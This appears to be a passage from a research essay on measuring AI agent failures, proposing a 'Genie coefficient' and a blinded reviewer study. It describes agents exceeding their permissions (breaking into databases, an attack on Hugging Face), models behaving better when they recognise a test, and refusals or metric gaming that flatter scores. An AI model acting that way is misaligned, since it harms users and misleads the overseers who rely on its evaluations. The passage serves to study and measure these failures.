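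Repair time looks much too short if researchers leave out reports that are still open. Suppose a project fixes 12 of 100 reported flaws in a median of ten days, and the other 88 are still open after 100 days. The median for all 100 flaws is then more than 100 days. The share of reports fixed within 90 days is easier to compare.

### The Genie coefficient

*Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, July 2026) proposes a measure of the gap between what a user asked an AI system to do and what it did. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality. The paper describes two kinds of genie. A *Dionysus genie*, named after the god who granted King Midas's wish, takes a request literally and produces something the user never wanted. Asked for coffee, it might buy a coffee plantation. A *golem genie* does what the user wanted but causes damage in the process,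 for example by breaking into an airline's database to book a seat on a full flight.

Ordinary mistakes, such as fetching the second quarter's figures instead of the third's, do not count as genie-like behavior, and neither do attacks in which an outsider tricks the agent. People have to do the judging because the standard is what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean.

A benchmark would put agents in a sealed copy of a real system, with tools they could misuse and shortcuts they could take. Some tasks would be impossible to complete without cheating. Others would repeat one request in several contexts where the right response differs. Schneier and Raghavan want researchers to score the two kinds of genie separately and together, weight each failure by the harm it would do, and judge agents by their worst behaviour. They also want researchers to test the same model in harnesses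 that give it more or less freedom, to find out which restrictions work.

A simple measure of how badly an agent behaves at its worst could have judges score each run from 0 (what a reasonable person would expect) to 1 (severe harm), keep the worst score from several runs of each task, and average these over all tasks. Every agent would need the same number of runs per task, because an agent given more runs would tend to look worse. For example, an agent that misbehaves in 5% of runs has a 64% chance of misbehaving at least once in 20 runs.

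An agent that refused every task would get a perfect score of 0. Schneier and Raghavan foresee this and say the coefficient should not be reported alone. Publishing the success rate beside it would expose the refusals, but an agent could still ask far too many questions. *CLEAT* (2026), which describes a way to train agents to ask for clarification, addresses this with two measures. Its agent asked a question on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether a question was needed on 84% of all instructions, vague and complete. Other methods that asked about equally often differed considerably on the second measure.

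Judges will also disagree about what is reasonable. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) offers a more exact rule for one kind of case. If a user asks an agent to cancel a reservation and the search finds two, the agent may cancel one only after it has established which one fits the request, the user has told it which one to cancel, or it has told the user it is unsure while the cancellation can still be undone. Judges could apply this rule consistently, but it would not help them decide whether an agent should pose as a thousand customers to get a concert ticket.

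As of November 2026, nobody seems to have built the coefficient, though parts of it exist. Qu and colleagues measure something close to golem behaviour, and Ji's wrong-object count covers some misreadings of a request. Neither main score weights violations by harm. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey published the same month as the proposal, lists only one paper on measuring unrequested actions, by Qu and colleagues.

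Building the test also carries a risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had impossible tasks, powerful tools and a supposedly sealed environment, and the proposal recommends a similar setup. The test would therefore need much stronger isolation than OpenAI's had.

### A study that could decide the question

Zhou and colleagues varied both generators and checkers, but on exam-style problems with known answers. Chen and Stratton followed real work, but could not vary the model. A decisive study would combine the two approaches:

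1. Several companies supply thousands of real tasks that nobody has solved yet.
2. Three or more generations of one developer's models attempt every task in the same harness, and engineers solve some of them too.
3. Reviewers get the outputs in random order without knowing who or what produced them, as in METR's study of project maintainers. Nobody reviews two solutions to one task.
4. The organisers plant errors of the same standard kinds in some of the correct outputs from every generation.
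5. In one arm, the checkers stay the same throughout. In the other, each new generator faces the newest AI reviewer and tools. Human reviewers have 30 minutes per output in both arms.
6. Experts with much more time audit the outputs afterwards, and the companies record any faults that appear over the next six months.

The reviewers should also guess which outputs came from a model. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed, and their attitudes toward AI may have affected their verdicts.

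Tracking how many natural errors reviewers catch, meaning those the models make themselves, shows whether mistakes are becoming harder to find. Planted errors serve as a control because they stay the same from one generation of models to the next. If reviewers catch a smaller share of the natural errors but just as many planted ones, the models' own mistakes have become subtler. If they catch a smaller share of both, the outputs may have become harder to read or the reviewers less attentive.

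| Detection with the same checkers | Detection with upgraded checkers | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Steady or rising | Rising | Errors are no harder to find, and the gap is narrowing |
| Falling | Steady or rising | Errors are harder to find, but better checkers make up for it |
| Falling | Falling | The gap is widening even for those who buy the newest checkers |
| Steady | Falling | The new checkers may share the new generators' blind spots |

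The second row would support both sides. Pessimists would be right about the errors, and optimists about what a company can do about them.

The same tasks could also measure the intent and coordination gaps. For the intent gap, the organisers could give each model a full and a vague version of every instruction. For the coordination gap, they could have groups of agents attempt tasks that single agents had also tried. They could then plot each measure against a general capability index, as Engels and colleagues did for checkers and the systems they check, and compare the slopes.

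The main obstacle is the size of the study, which needs about 330 wrong outputs from each generator in each arm to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 25% miss rate from a 35% one by the usual statistical standard. If the newest model errs on 4% of outputs, reviewers in each arm would have to read about 8,250 of its outputs, which takes more than 4,000 hours at half an hour each. The experts could reduce this by auditing the outputs first and giving reviewers a set with a higher share of wrong ones. That share would have to be the same for every generation, and a smaller trial at natural error rates could show how much less careful reviewers become when errors are rare.

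### An example with rising totals and falling rates

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Suppose a company's generator gains 15 points on the index, and the company records the following figures, which are invented for this example.

| | Before | After | Change per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs per month | 1,000 | 3,000 | +7.6% |
| Share wrong | 8% | 4% | −4.5% |
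| Share of errors missed | 25% | 35% | +2.3% |
| Escaped errors per month | 20 | 42 | +5.1% |
| Escaped errors per 1,000 outputs | 20 | 14 | −2.3% |

Escaped errors multiply by 2.1 over 15 points. The growth per point is

2.1^(1/15) − 1 ≈ 5%

Economists would call this a semi-elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for each added unit of another. An ordinary elasticity compares two percentage changes, but a percentage change in the index means little because its zero point is arbitrary.

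The verification gap has widened when measured by the detection rate, since checkers now miss 35% of errors instead of 25%. Each output is nevertheless safer than before, while the company as a whole has about twice as many faults to deal with. Reporting only one of these results would be misleading. Under the harm identity, total harm would stay level if the average escaped error did slightly less than half as much damage as before. The number of escaped errors would have stayed at 20 if volume had grown by 43% instead of tripling.

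The counts are also too small for much confidence. If escaped errors occur independently, counts of 20 and 42 are consistent with a true growth rate from about 1.4% to 8.9% per point. The rate per output could have changed by anything from a 59% fall to a 19% rise. One company's monthly count would therefore be good evidence that total escaped errors rose, but weak evidence that each output became safer.

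### What could distort the results

In the example, volume tripled while the generator improved, but a new sales target or a cheaper subscription could have caused the growth. To separate the effect of capability from that of adoption, the company could randomly assign its teams to the older or the newer model each month and log which model wrote each change. If teams with the newer model submitted 20% more changes, the newer model would account for a 20% increase in volume.

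People give stronger models harder work, so the overall error share can rise even as models improve. Suppose a new model cuts the error share from 5% to 2% on easy tasks and from 20% to 10% on hard ones, while hard tasks grow from 20% to 80% of the work. The overall error share rises from 8% to 8.4%, even though it at least halves on both kinds of task. Tracking both what the model can do and what users experience requires testing every generation on the same set of tasks as well as on a sample of current ones.

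If errors are planted in the code, the organisers of a test know how many there are and can count those that were missed. The number of undetected natural errors has to be estimated, and capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, may work. If one auditor finds 30 errors, another finds 20, and 12 of these are the same, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. Together they have found 38, so about 12 remain. The estimate will be too low if both auditors overlook the same kinds of error. This is likely if both are models with similar training, so a person and a fuzzer would make a better pair. Code from each generation of models also needs the same follow-up period, because there has been more time to find faults in older code.

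A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Researchers could vary how realistic a test is and see whether bad behaviour is more common in the more realistic versions. If it is, the less realistic versions understate the problem. Researchers could also mix test tasks into ordinary work and compare the rate of out-of-scope actions with the rate in a company's logs, using the same definition of "out-of-scope" for both.

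Any of these measures can become a flawed proxy once developers optimise for it. When Huang and colleagues made the rules ambiguous, DeepSeek V4 Flash's task completion rate was 5 points higher than GLM-5.3's, but its rate of completing tasks without breaking a rule was 12.7 points lower. A developer rewarded only for completed tasks would have picked the wrong model. Reporting measures in pairs, such as detection with false alarms or repair time with the share of fixes that fail, makes them harder to game. Keeping some tasks secret and replacing them regularly also helps.

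The worst harms are too rare to measure by counting. If an agent completes n independent runs without a disaster, the chance of a disaster on each run is below 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the chance is below one in a million takes about three million such runs. Researchers can instead count near misses, such as an attempt to delete a live database that a permission setting blocked. This works only if the ratio of near misses to disasters stays stable, but a stronger agent might get past the block more often. Companies could also pool their incident records, so that an event each sees once in ten years becomes frequent enough to study.

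### Data that researchers could reuse

| Existing data | What they could measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' problems and checkers | Detection rate with fixed checkers | Recent generators, real tasks |
| Huang and colleagues' 336 task versions | Cost of vagueness | Earlier and later models, answers to agents' questions |
| Ji and colleagues' 2,208 prompts | Wrong-object and overly broad actions | Several generations of one model family |
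| Qu and colleagues' 500 scenarios | Out-of-scope runs | Weights for harm |
| CooperBench's 652 tasks | Group advantage | Recent models, larger groups |
| METR's maintainer reviews | Human judgement of real code | Planted errors, fixed review time |
| curl's and Anthropic's vulnerability records | Repair time, duplicates | Dates and reasons for reports that remain open |

Some of these measurements need changes before anyone uses them to track a trend. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol help draft the vague instructions, then tested the same model on them. They reviewed the drafts, but a repeat should use instructions that no tested model wrote. Qu and colleagues rechecked a sample of 50 runs by hand and found that about a quarter of those their program had flagged were false alarms, all in one type of scenario. They kept full records of each run, so anyone with access to the records could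 correct the program's flagging rule and rescore the old runs.

The simplest first step would be to have current models solve Zhou's problems and give the solutions to the original 15 checkers. But many of the problems may now be too easy. A model that gets 99% of the 2,347 mathematics problems right would produce only about 23 wrong solutions. With 64 attempts at each problem, it would produce about 1,500 wrong solutions, though most of these could come from the same few problems.
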